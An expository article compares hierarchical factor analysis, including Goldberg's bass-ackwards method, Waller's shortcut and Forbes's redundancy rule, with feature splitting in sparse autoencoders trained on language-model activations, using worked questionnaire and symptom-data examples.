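# What hierarchical factor analysis teaches about feature splitting in sparse dictionaries

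## Factors, sparse dictionaries and what it means for a unit to split

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods, developed largely in psychology, that describe many correlated measurements using a few underlying variables. In 1904 Charles Spearman used an early form to argue that a single general ability lies behind pupils' results in different school subjects, and psychologists used later forms to develop the Big Five model of personality (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a more recent tool with a related purpose. It is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, use SAEs to try to find the separate properties of a text that the larger network represents.

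With either method, the analyst chooses in advance how many units to extract. In factor analysis the units are factors, and in an autoencoder they are the patterns in its "dictionary". When the analyst raises the number, several narrower units tend to replace a broad one. Psychologists have long argued over which of these units to believe in, and they have developed procedures for deciding. Interpretability researchers met the same problem in 2023. Whether they can borrow the procedures depends on how similar the two methods are.

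### Components and factors in a short questionnaire

Jeffrey Girard's statistical package ackwards (2026) includes a data set small enough to follow by hand. It contains a thousand people's answers, on a six-point scale, to 25 short statements, or items, such as "Make friends easily" and "Get angry easily". There are five items for each of the Big Five traits, and 875 people answered every item.

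The analysis starts from a correlation matrix, which has a number between −1 and 1 for each pair of items, showing how closely people's answers to the two items go together. Twenty-five items make 300 pairs. Items about sociability correlate with each other, as do items about moodiness. The aim is to replace this large table with a few variables that reproduce its main pattern.

People often confuse two ways of doing that. One is to compute components, which are exact weighted sums of the items. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum that varies most from person to person, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with it, and so on. As Shalizi explains in *Factor Models* (2016), the weights are the top eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the procedure is algebra, with no theory about what produced people's answers. In the questionnaire, the largest component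 has an eigenvalue of 5.80, so it carries as much variance as 5.8 single items, or 23.2 percent of the total.

A factor is something more ambitious, an estimated hidden variable that accounts for what the items share. The model is

$$x = \Lambda \xi + \epsilon$$

where $x$ is one person's list of 25 standardised answers, $\xi$ is that person's position on a handful of factors, $\Lambda$ is a table of weights, and $\epsilon$ is whatever is peculiar to each item, including noise. If the model is right, the correlation matrix must equal $\Lambda\Phi\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$. Here $\Phi$ holds the correlations among the factors, and $\Psi$ has entries only on its diagonal. So the factors alone have to explain why any two different items correlate. A component has no such job, and it mixes shared variance with variance that belongs to a single item.

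With five factors and 25 item-specific parts, the model has 30 unknowns for each person and only 25 answers to determine them. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) shows that, for this reason, a person's position on a factor stays uncertain even when every weight in the model is known exactly, and that the uncertainty disappears only as the number of observed variables grows without limit. Components do not have this uncertainty. Girard's worked example extracts components, although its documentation calls them factors, as is common.

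Each entry of $\Lambda$ is a loading, the strength of the link between one item and one factor or component. For uncorrelated components, the loading is the correlation between the item and the component. In the five-component solution, ackwards lists a component that loads 0.75 on "Make friends easily" and −0.75 on "Find it difficult to approach others". The negative sign means that people high on the component tend to disagree with the second statement. An analyst would call this component extraversion. Squaring a loading gives the share of the item's variance that the component accounts for, which is a little over half for both statements. A person's position on the component is a factor score. For a component, this score is a weighted sum of the person's standardised answers, with fixed weights.

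Components are rarely easy to read at first, because the largest one carries as much variance as any weighted sum can and so tends to involve items of every kind. Analysts therefore rotate the solution, which means they re-express the same components in new axes. This changes the loadings but not the joint fit. The common method, varimax, keeps the components uncorrelated and picks the axes that make the squared loadings within each component vary as much as possible, so that a few items load heavily and the others hardly at all. In the questionnaire, the five components each account for between 6.2 and 23.2 percent of the variance before rotation and between 9.1 and 13.8 percent after it, but their total is 58.4 percent both times. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues, 2026) traces the goal to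 what Louis Thurstone in 1937 called simple structure, meaning a few large loadings for each variable and the rest near zero. Simple structure is a standard of readability, since all rotations fit the data equally well.

The analyst still has to choose how many components to keep. Keeping all 25 would reproduce the answers perfectly but simplify nothing. In the example, one component explains 23.2 percent of the variance, and two, three, four and five explain 35.5, 44.6, 52.2 and 58.4 percent. The gains shrink with no obvious place to stop. Statisticians have devised stopping rules such as parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds those from random data of the same shape. Girard's package runs several such rules on the questionnaire, and the results range from four to six components, although the items were written to measure five traits.

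The blog post *Factor analysis through the lens of prediction* treats the number of factors as a hyperparameter, a setting that the analyst chooses before fitting. It counts 150 free parameters in a model of 25 items with five factors, compared with 325 in an unrestricted covariance matrix. One could pick the number of factors that best predicts the answers of people left out of the fitting, but this would not determine the rotation, because every rotation makes the same predictions.

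### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called its activations. Most of these numbers have no single clear meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is hard to interpret on its own, much as a questionnaire item would be if people agreed with it for four unrelated reasons.

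The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, so a network with more features than that must let some of their directions overlap, and reading off one feature then picks up some of another. The overlap does little harm if features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features will seldom be present together. In the simplest case, two features share one number, which the first raises and the second lowers. As long as they rarely occur together, a positive value indicates the first and a negative value the second. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers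 both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, whereas every linear decoder loses at least half the variance of each.

If superposition is right, the thing to look for is a long list of directions of which any one input uses only a few. That is what an SAE looks for. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f(x)$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

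$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of $f(x)$ can be exactly zero. Each latent has its own entry in $f(x)$, called its activation, and its own column of $W_d$, called its decoder direction, which has length one. These columns form the dictionary. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus the decoder directions of the active latents, each multiplied by that latent's activation.

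Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over many activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all latent activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser activations and worse reconstructions. The decoder directions need a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

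Researchers report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on one input. The penalty in this loss controls L0 only indirectly. It also makes activations smaller than they should be, because shrinking them reduces the penalty even when the same latents fire. Later designs address this in different ways. TopK autoencoders fix L0 by keeping a set number of the largest values and dropping the rest. JumpReLU autoencoders give every latent a learned threshold and penalise the number of active latents directly.

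The other main setting is dictionary size, the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues worked with a single-layer language model whose central block has 512 neurons. They fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, training on about eight billion activation vectors collected from a large body of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, researchers trained a dictionary of 34 million latents for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and roughly 12 million of those latents were live. These figures describe the dictionaries and are not counts of the models' features, just as extracting six factors from the questionnaire would not prove that personality has six dimensions.

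Bricken and colleagues, like many who followed them, call latents "features". *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses "latent" for the learned piece of the autoencoder and "feature" for a property of the model's representations or behaviour that a latent may capture. The distinction matters when one latent splits into three, because it is still an open question whether the model had one feature, three, or some other number.

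### One unit becomes several

A level is the solution with a given number of units. At the four-component level of the questionnaire, one component combines sociability with concern for other people. At the five-component level, it is replaced by the extraversion component already described and a component that loads on agreeableness items such as "Know how to comfort others" and "Inquire about others' well-being". People's scores on the broad component correlate 0.84 with their scores on extraversion and 0.55 with their scores on agreeableness. Because the five components are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of these correlations, 0.70 and 0.30, are the shares of the broad component's variance that each explains. They sum to about 1, so the broad component is almost entirely a blend of the two narrower ones, in a proportion of about seven to three.

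The best-known example of splitting in sparse dictionaries involves base64, a way of writing arbitrary data with 64 ordinary characters. It turns a picture, for instance, into a long string of apparently random letters and digits. In Bricken and colleagues' 512-latent dictionary, one latent seems to activate on every token of such a string. In their 4,096-latent dictionary, three latents together appear to cover the same tokens. One activates more on letters and another more on digits.

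The remaining latent had no obvious rule. The researchers got a clue from a token it responded to strongly, "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They then decoded the strings that activated each latent most. The puzzling latent's strings contained stretches of readable text in ASCII, the standard code for English characters, while the top examples for the other two did not. So the larger dictionary had separated base64 that encodes text from base64 that encodes other data, a distinction the researchers had not been looking for. The letter and digit latents predict much the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives other digits much less weight. The researchers think this difference comes from how the model's text is split into tokens. Two adjacent digits would usually have formed one token, so a token of digits is followed by something else. At 16,384 latents, the number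 devoted to base64 rises well beyond three.

Interpretability researchers call it feature splitting when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. In both fields, a split is a relation between two descriptions of the same data, although the word suggests a process. The four-component and five-component solutions describe the same 875 people, and the language model is the same whichever dictionary one trains on it.

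The relation is tighter in the questionnaire. Before rotation, the four-component solution consists of the first four of the five components, so the larger solution contains everything in the smaller one, and the seven-to-three blend follows by arithmetic. The two dictionaries are trained separately, so the larger one need not contain what the smaller one does. Bricken and colleagues infer the split from the overlap between the tokens on which the latents fire and from the small angles between their decoder directions. This is good evidence for base64, where the coverage is close to complete, but it shows only that the latents resemble each other, perhaps partially.

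### What corresponds to what

The table pairs the parts of the two methods, using the questionnaire and the 4,096-latent dictionary as examples. No published study appears to have applied the psychologists' full procedure to SAEs, so most of these pairings are proposals.

| Part of the analysis | Questionnaire | Language model | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 875 people | About 8 billion activation vectors, each from one text token | Close, though many tokens come from the same passage |
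| Observed variables | 25 items | 512 neurons | Close in form; items have a plain meaning and most neurons do not |
| Units | 5 components or factors | 4,096 latents | The proposal at the centre of the comparison |
| Link between variable and unit | Loading | Entry in the latent's decoder direction | Close |
| Position of a case on a unit | Score, seldom zero | Latent activation, usually zero | Loose |
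| Level | Number of factors | Dictionary size | Close; the analyst chooses both |
| Choice of axes | Rotation after fitting | No separate step; the sparsity penalty acts during training | No counterpart |
| Route to the solution | Exact, for components | Gradual training from a random start | No counterpart |
| Intervention on a unit | Hardly possible | Routine | No counterpart |

Part of the comparison has a firm mathematical basis. Peeters points out that the common factor model can be viewed as a linear autoencoder, with the loadings as the decoder and the rule for estimating scores as the encoder. An SAE adds the cut-off at zero, the penalty and the extra latents. In one respect it resembles component analysis more than factor analysis, because the trained encoder gives each latent a definite activation on each token, whereas a person's factor score is uncertain. It is still uncertain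 whether the latent matches a feature of the model.

The difference in observed variables, shown in the table row, affects how researchers name what they find. Psychologists name a factor by reading the items that load on it. An interpretability researcher who looked up the largest entries in a decoder direction would find a list of neurons, each with several unrelated meanings. So researchers instead read the passages of text on which the latent is most active, as they did by hand with the base64 strings. The equivalent in psychology would be naming extraversion by meeting the thirty most extraverted people in the sample.

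### Differences that limit the comparison

Factor analysis keeps fewer units than there are variables. Peeters assumes fewer than half as many, which would allow at most twelve factors for the questionnaire. SAEs usually have more latents than there are neurons, such as 4,096 latents for 512 neurons. Shi and colleagues explain why. Component and factor analysis return at most as many directions as the data have dimensions, so if a network holds more features than that, neither method can give each feature its own direction. The psychologist's series of solutions therefore ends, at 25 components in the example, whereas a researcher studying splitting in SAEs can always train a larger dictionary. The base64 split begins at 512 units, where a component analysis of the same activations would have to stop.

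Having more directions than dimensions also means that many different combinations of latents could rebuild the same activation vector. Since these combinations are equally accurate, an SAE is trained to favor sparse ones. This preference for sparsity is the biggest difference between SAEs and factor analysis. A factor explains why items correlate, and everyone in the sample has a score on it, whether high, low or in between, while a latent helps rebuild activations but is inactive on nearly all of them.

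Psychometricians also seek sparsity, but in the loadings, where simple structure means having few large ones. Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues review methods that pursue it by putting an L1 penalty on the loadings, so that each factor involves few items. The SAE loss above has a penalty of the same mathematical form, but on the activations, so that each token involves few latents, while a decoder direction may involve any number of neurons. The two kinds of split therefore rest on different evidence. The evidence for separating extraversion from agreeableness is the pattern of correlations among the ten items concerned. A latent may divide because the model makes the distinction, or because dividing it lowers the loss for some other reason, and we cannot tell which from the loss alone.

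Then there is the way each method reaches its answer. Two psychologists who extract components from the same correlation matrix get the same components, apart from reversed signs and the rare case of tied eigenvalues. What they may disagree about is rotation, and a linear autoencoder leaves them the same freedom. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the short proof. Take a decoder $W$ whose columns have length one and stand at right angles, and multiply it by any rotation $Q$. Since

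$$(WQ)(WQ)^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top},$$

the reconstruction of every input stays the same, while the individual latents all change.

A sparsity penalty removes most of this freedom. Suppose one latent is active on a token with a value of 1. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, two latents are active at 0.71 each. The reconstruction is equally good, but the sum of activations rises from 1 to 1.41, and the penalty rises with it. Component analysis has no such penalty to favor some axes over others, but it does have an exact solution. No formula gives the best dictionary for an SAE. Training starts from random numbers and improves them step by step, and a second run from other random numbers can end with a partly different set of latents, so the units are less definite than the penalty alone would suggest. Component analysis doesn't vary in this way, so a psychologist who sees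 an unfamiliar component at a new level can rule out the random starting point as the cause.

The last difference favours interpretability researchers, who can test what a latent does by removing it. Bricken and colleagues run the language model on a passage up to the layer in question, compute the latents, subtract one latent's direction multiplied by its activation, and let the model finish. They then record how much the probability of each following token has changed. They can rerun the same passage with a different latent removed, or with none, and keep everything else fixed. Psychologists can treat people, train them or put them in new situations, but they cannot remove a person's extraversion for one answer on a questionnaire and leave the rest of the person unchanged. For evidence that a factor is more than a summary of the items, they have had to rely largely on new samples and on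 how well scores predict other things about people.

This advantage is limited when it comes to splitting. Subtracting the small dictionary's single base64 latent would test whether its direction matters to the model's predictions, and the same test could be run on each of the three latents in the larger dictionary. All four directions could matter. An intervention can therefore establish that the model uses a direction, but not which level of detail we should use to describe it.

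## Tracing how factors split as more are extracted

In *Doing it all Bass-Ackwards*, the personality psychologist Lewis Goldberg (2006) suggested keeping all the solutions with different numbers of factors and measuring how they relate to one another. Psychologists often treat the choice among three, four and five factors as having one right answer. Goldberg named his method bass-ackwards analysis because it runs from one broad unit down to many narrow ones, whereas researchers more often build a hierarchy upward by grouping narrow factors into broader ones.

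### Goldberg's procedure

The analyst first extracts a single component from the items and computes everyone's score on it. The analyst then extracts two components from the same items, rotates them with varimax, and computes everyone's scores on both. The analyst repeats this with three components, then four, up to a chosen depth. Each level is a new analysis of the original items, so the two-component solution is not made by dividing the single component.

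The last step is to correlate people's scores at each level with their scores at the next. For the 25-item questionnaire, five levels give 2 + 6 + 12 + 20 = 40 correlations. For each component, the analyst treats the most strongly correlated component one level up as its parent and draws an arrow from parent to child. ackwards produces the series below, in which emotional stability is neuroticism with its sign reversed.

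| Levels | Component that divides | Its children, with correlations | Components that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | The single component | A broad blend of the other traits (0.89); emotional stability (0.46) | None |
| 2 to 3 | The broad blend | Sociability with concern for others (0.87); conscientiousness with openness (0.48) | Emotional stability (0.99) |
| 3 to 4 | Conscientiousness with openness | Conscientiousness (0.73); openness (0.68) | Emotional stability (0.98); sociability with concern for others (0.99) |
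| 4 to 5 | Sociability with concern for others | Extraversion (0.84); agreeableness (0.55) | Emotional stability (1.00); conscientiousness (0.98); openness (0.99) |

These 14 correlations are the only ones of the 40 that reach 0.3. At each step, one component splits and the others stay almost unchanged. Emotional stability separates first and hardly changes after that.

Goldberg used varimax, which keeps the components within a level uncorrelated, so a correlation between two levels reflects only the two components concerned. An oblique rotation lets components within a level correlate, which is often more realistic for that level, but a child may then correlate with a component only because that component correlates with the child's real parent. For oblique rotations, the software described in ackwards' *Choosing an Engine* reports a second coefficient that removes this indirect overlap.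 William Revelle's function, described in psych's *The Bass-Ackward factoring algorithm discussed by Goldberg*, uses an oblique rotation by default, so two analysts who keep each package's default settings can get different diagrams from the same data.

### Correlations without scores

Goldberg computed the scores and then correlated them, which requires every person's answers. Waller (2007), in *A general method for computing hierarchical component structures by Goldberg's Bass-Ackwards method*, showed that the scores are unnecessary. Let $Z$ be the table of standardised answers, with a row for each of $n$ people and a column for each item, so that $R = Z^{\top}Z/(n-1)$ is the correlation matrix. Let $W_a$ hold the weights that turn answers into scores at the level with $a$ units, one column per unit. The scores are then $ZW_a$, and their covariances with the scores at level $b$ are

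$$\frac{(ZW_a)^{\top}(ZW_b)}{n-1} = W_a^{\top} R\, W_b .$$

If the weights give every score a variance of one, these covariances are correlations. The right-hand side contains no individual's answers, so anyone with a correlation matrix can do the analysis, even when the original answers are confidential.

The formula also works for factors, once the analyst has chosen weights for estimating the factor scores. On the questionnaire, switching from components to factors makes little difference. The single unit's correlations with its two children change from 0.89 and 0.46 to 0.91 and 0.42.

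The formula is exact only for the correlation matrix it is given. For the questionnaire, ackwards uses polychoric correlations, which treat each six-point answer as a coarse measurement of a continuous quantity. The formula gives a correlation of 0.55 between agreeableness and its parent factor, while scores computed from people's actual answers correlate at 0.53.

For rotated principal components, the formula becomes much simpler. Waller (2006) had already used the simpler version in a short computer program. Write the correlation matrix as $R = ULU^{\top}$, where the columns of $U$ are its eigenvectors and $L$ holds the eigenvalues, largest first. The weights for the first $a$ components, scaled to give scores a variance of one, are $U_aL_a^{-1/2}$. Rotating them means multiplying by a rotation matrix $T_a$. Therefore

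$$W_a^{\top} R\, W_b = T_a^{\top} L_a^{-1/2}\, U_a^{\top}\,(ULU^{\top})\,U_b\, L_b^{-1/2}\, T_b = T_a^{\top}\,[\,I_a \mid 0\,]\,T_b .$$

The middle block is an identity matrix with a column of zeros for each extra component at level $b$. The eigenvalues have cancelled, so the correlations between levels depend only on the rotations, although the eigenvalues still help determine which rotations varimax picks.

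This result also shows that when four components split into five, exactly one component's worth of variance is new, and the rotation spreads it over all five. The squared entries in each row of the matrix add up to one, because the larger solution contains everything in the smaller one, so the four rows add up to four. The total over the five columns would be five if none of the variance were new.

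In the questionnaire, most of the new variance goes to agreeableness. Its parent accounts for about 30 percent of the variance in agreeableness scores, and the other three components at the fourth level can account for at most another 6 percent. At least 64 percent was therefore not in the four-component solution, even though the arrow makes agreeableness look like a piece of the broader component.

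The shortcut does not work for sparse autoencoders. A latent's activation is cut off at zero, so it is not a weighted sum of the neurons' values, and the correlations among neurons do not determine how two latents correlate. A researcher has to run both dictionaries on the same tokens and correlate the activations, much as Goldberg did with people's scores.

### A four-variable example

Suppose there are four items in two pairs. The items within each pair correlate 0.6, and every correlation across the pairs is 0.2:

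$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue is 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.0, and its component weights all four items equally. The next is 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2, and its component is the first pair minus the second. The last two are 0.4 each. The component at the top of the hierarchy therefore accounts for half of the total variance.

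At the two-component level, varimax turns the axes by 45 degrees. One rotated component then loads 0.89 on the items of the first pair and 0.11 on the others, and the other component does the reverse. The rotation matrix is

$$T_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its first row holds the correlations of the single component with the two rotated ones, and both are 0.707.

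The general formula gives the same answer. The single component's weight is 0.3536 for every item. The first rotated component's weights are 0.573 for each item in its own pair and −0.073 for each item in the other pair, and these four weights sum to 1.0. Since every row of $R$ sums to 2.0, the correlation between the two components is 0.3536 × 2.0 × 1.0, or 0.707.

Now lower the correlation across the pairs to 0.01 and leave everything else alone.

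| | Cross-pair correlation 0.2 | Cross-pair correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| Second eigenvalue | 1.20 | 1.58 |
| Correlation between the two pairs' total scores | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Single component's correlation with each rotated component | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The two pairs now have almost nothing in common, yet the diagram is the same as before, with one component at the top and two strong arrows leading down from it. The largest eigenvalue was much larger than the second and is now only slightly larger, but the eigenvalues cancel out of the correlations between levels. Varimax rotates by 45 degrees in both cases because the pairs are equally coherent, however weakly they relate to each other.

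Changing the sign of the cross-pair correlation changes only the signs on the arrows. When the correlation is −0.01, the largest component is the difference between the pairs, and it correlates at 0.707 with one rotated component and −0.707 with the other. When the correlation is zero, the two largest eigenvalues are equal, so the single component is not uniquely defined.

A reader who sees two arrows of 0.7 coming from one box may conclude that a general factor lies behind both narrower ones, when the data contain almost no general factor. A principal component analysis always has a largest component, and that component must correlate with at least one component at the next level.

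### Whether the result is a hierarchy

Goldberg wrote that one can view the correlations as path coefficients, the numbers on the arrows of a causal diagram that show the strength of each effect. *Goldberg's Fake Hierarchical Factor Analysis*, a hostile blog post from Replication Index, derives a contradiction from this reading. In one of Goldberg's figures, the general factor correlates 0.79 and 0.62 with the two factors below it. If it caused both, they should correlate at 0.79 × 0.62, or 0.49. But varimax has made them uncorrelated, so the arrows cannot represent ordinary causes.

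The post recommends reading the arrows upward, as a record of what an analyst loses by using fewer factors. Read this way, a correlation of 0.79 means that the one-factor solution retains 62 percent of the variance in that narrower factor. This reading is correct and fits Waller's algebra. The post also uses it to make a stronger claim, that an analyst can tell from the loss whether a general factor exists.

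The example is an analysis by Wright and colleagues (2012) of 2,461 undergraduates' answers to a 220-item inventory of maladaptive personality traits. When two factors merge into one, the single factor keeps 72 percent of the variance in internalising traits, such as anxiety, and 32 percent in externalising traits, such as hostility. The losses, 28 and 68 percent, add up to 96. They would add up to 100 if the two factors were independent, so the post concludes that the factors are practically independent and that there is no strong general factor.

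This inference fails for the same reason as the one it was meant to refute. For varimax-rotated components, the retained shares and the losses each always add up to 100 percent. In the four-variable example, the single component retains half of each rotated component whether the pairs correlate 0.2 or 0.01. A total loss near 100 percent is therefore not evidence for or against a general factor.

The post has better evidence in the correlations among the five factors that Wright and colleagues allowed to correlate. Negative affect correlates only 0.04 with antagonism and 0.09 with disinhibition, although other pairs reach 0.44. On the 25-item questionnaire, an oblique rotation gives a correlation of 0.21 between the two factors at the second level, and at most 0.34 between any two factors at the same level. These traits overlap, but much less than one might expect from the 0.89 on the top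 arrow.

Goldberg claimed little more than his critics allow. He acknowledged that many factor theorists would not call his structures hierarchical and wrote that, for them, "one might think of the present procedure in a metaphorical sense". He also wrote of the path coefficients that "strictly speaking they are akin to part-whole correlations". Replication Index quotes both passages as admissions of failure, but they also fairly describe what the method computes.

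According to Revelle's documentation for psych, the broad factors in a standard hierarchical model are factors of the narrower factors, whereas the factors at every level of a bass-ackwards analysis are factors of the original items, and the arrows only organise separate solutions. An analyst who uses varimax has to factor the items at every level, because varimax factors do not correlate with each other and so leave nothing for a higher factor to explain. Researchers who want to test for a general factor can fit a confirmatory model, which specifies the hierarchy in advance and can fail to match the data.

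An arrow can also be correct when one of the factors it joins is poorly defined. When ackwards fits three factors to the questionnaire, the RMSEA, a common measure of misfit, is 0.108, and by convention a good fit needs about 0.06 or less. The correlations between the second and third levels still describe the scores accurately, but the three factors do not reproduce the items' correlations well. Conversely, a good fit at one level would not show that the arrows leading to it are correct, because the fit concerns that level alone.

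### Correlating every pair of levels

In the table of splits, emotional stability appears at all four levels from two to five. Goldberg's diagram shows this as three nearly perfect correlations in a row, and readers must judge for themselves whether the four components are the same thing. Longer series of solutions make this problem worse because they contain more of these repetitions.

In 2023 the psychologist Miriam Forbes proposed an extension of Goldberg's method, published in *Psychological Methods* as *Improving hierarchical models of individual differences* (2024). The analyst first correlates scores between all pairs of levels, not just adjacent ones, and removes redundant units. The analyst can also remove artefacts, then draws the strongest correlations among the remaining units, even where these skip levels. Forbes illustrated the steps with a hypothetical example and three simulations,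 and compared the results on real data with those of Goldberg's original method and cluster analysis.

On the questionnaire, correlating all pairs of levels raises the number of correlations from 40 to 85. To find redundant components, ackwards follows Forbes's own code. It starts with a component at a deep level and, at each higher level, picks the component that correlates most strongly with the starting one. It continues as long as that correlation is at least 0.9 in absolute value, which means the two share at least 81 percent of their variance. These components form a chain, and the analyst keeps one of them.

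The analyst keeps one component from each chain. If the chain reaches the deepest level of the analysis, the analyst keeps the bottom component, which is the most specific version. If it stops earlier, the analyst keeps the top component, which is the broadest. The analyst also keeps every component that belongs to no chain.

Emotional stability at level two correlates 0.97 with its version at level five, so the rule keeps the level-five version and marks those at levels two, three and four as redundant. Conscientiousness and openness at level four are redundant in the same way. The factor combining sociability with concern for others appears at levels three and four, where the two versions correlate 0.99, but it splits at level five. Its chain therefore ends at level four, and the rule keeps the level-three version.

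Altogether, the rule marks six of the 15 components, including all four at the fourth level. Extraversion and agreeableness then connect directly to the broader component at level three, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.56. The split between them remains, but the diagram no longer includes the four-component solution it seemed to come from.

Which copy the rule keeps depends partly on how many components the analyst extracts. If the analyst had stopped at four, the chain for sociability with concern for others would have reached the deepest level, and the rule would have kept the level-four version. The choice of copy matters little when the copies correlate 0.99, but because it depends on where the analyst stopped, the level at which a component is kept is not a finding about personality.

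The 0.9 threshold is also a convention. With the questionnaire, raising it to 0.95 changes nothing, but eight components count as redundant at 0.85 and nine at 0.80. The single component at the top level correlates 0.89 with the broad blend at level two, just below the threshold.

### Ten levels of 155 symptoms

Forbes's main example is much deeper. It uses data from the Assessing Mental Health study, which recruited Australian adults through social media advertisements. In *A detailed hierarchical model of psychopathology*, Forbes, Sunderland and colleagues analysed the answers of the 3,175 people who completed the full survey. The survey had 583 items on symptoms of mental disorder over the past month, each rated on a five-point scale from "never" to "always".

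Forbes and colleagues dropped 21 items, mostly about psychosis, to which at least 95 percent of people had answered "never". They then merged items that were too similar to count as separate symptoms, because a group of near-duplicates could have produced a narrow factor. The sample was about 80 percent female, and 53 percent of participants reported symptoms that met the full criteria for a depressive, anxiety or substance use disorder. The researchers considered this high rate useful because correlations between symptoms can only be measured if some people have them.

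The data set for the extension has 155 symptom variables covering 18 disorders. Forbes released the correlation matrix for these variables, and *Reproducing Forbes (2023)*, from the ackwards package, uses it to repeat her analysis. Because of Waller's result, the package doesn't need the 3,175 people's answers.

The analysis extracts one component at the first level, two at the second, and so on up to ten, for 55 in all. The single component at the first level, which Forbes interprets as a general factor of psychopathology, explains 31.4 percent of the variance, and the ten at the last level explain 57.6 percent. Comparing all 45 pairs of levels gives 1,320 correlations between components, four times as many as comparing only neighbouring levels. Of the correlations between components two or more levels apart, 48 exceed 0.9. One component at level six correlates at 1.000, to three decimal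 places, with a component at level eight.

One chain runs through every level from four to ten, and the rule keeps only the last of its seven members. Across the whole analysis, the rule marks 37 of the 55 components as redundant and keeps 18. Of those 18, 13 were kept from chains and five never belonged to one. The rule always keeps the ten components at the deepest level, so only eight of the 18 are broader.

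About two thirds of the boxes in a full diagram would therefore have been repeats. In any series of solutions, a reader who counts boxes will overestimate how much structure the analyst has found. But the figure of 18 depends on the depth and the threshold, and it is not an estimate of the number of real dimensions of mental disorder. A component that survives because it is unlike all the others may still fail to replicate, since it may be an accident of the sample. Forbes's optional search for artefacts addresses part of that problem, and checks in new data address more of it.

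### Neighbouring links and direct correlations

A simpler way to find a chain is to go from each component to its neighbour one level up and stop when a link falls below 0.9. This can give a different answer because correlation is not transitive. If A correlates 0.9 with B, and B correlates 0.9 with C, then A and C may correlate much less.

Each set of standardised scores can be pictured as an arrow of length one, with the correlation between two sets equal to the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees. Two turns of that size in the same direction add up to 52 degrees, a correlation of 0.62, and three add up to 78 degrees, a correlation of 0.22. After four, the arrows are more than 90 degrees apart and the correlation is negative. These are the worst cases, and successive turns will usually point in different directions, but the scores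 can still drift considerably over a chain of ten levels.

The opposite can also happen, because Varimax recomputes the axes at each level, and a component may rotate away at one level and back at the next. If the intermediate version correlates 0.88 with the versions above and below it, a rule based on neighbouring links breaks the chain there, even if those two versions are identical.

On the symptom data, the two rules give different results for 7 of the 54 components that have a level above them. Comparing only the totals would miss most of these differences, since 37 components are redundant under the direct rule and 36 under the neighbour rule. One component at the third level is redundant only under the direct rule. On the questionnaire, which has only five levels, the two rules give the same results.

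The direct rule suits Forbes's purpose better. Two components are redundant if an analyst could use either in place of the other, which depends on how strongly those two correlate, regardless of what lies between them. The neighbour rule measures whether a component changes gradually or abruptly, which could be useful in a study of how splits develop.

Anyone who links latents across a series of sparse autoencoders will face the same choice. Nobody appears to have tried Forbes's procedure on such a series yet. The case for direct comparisons would be stronger there than in psychology, because a larger dictionary does not necessarily contain a smaller one.

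### The strongest of many correlations

The last step of Forbes's method connects each surviving component to the component above it with which it correlates most strongly. The estimate of that correlation tends to be too high. Because the sample is finite, some correlations are overestimated and others underestimated, and picking the largest estimate favours the overestimated ones.

Suppose twenty links all have a true correlation of 0.80, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the twenty will average about 0.86. An analyst who reported that link as the strongest would be mistaking chance for a real difference. In practice the true values differ and the errors are related, so the bias is hard to calculate, but the largest estimate still tends to be too high.

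Correlating all pairs of levels, instead of only neighbouring ones, increases the number of possible parents. In a ten-level analysis, a component at the deepest level has 45 possible parents instead of nine. Removing redundant components shortens the list, but it relies on the same estimates.

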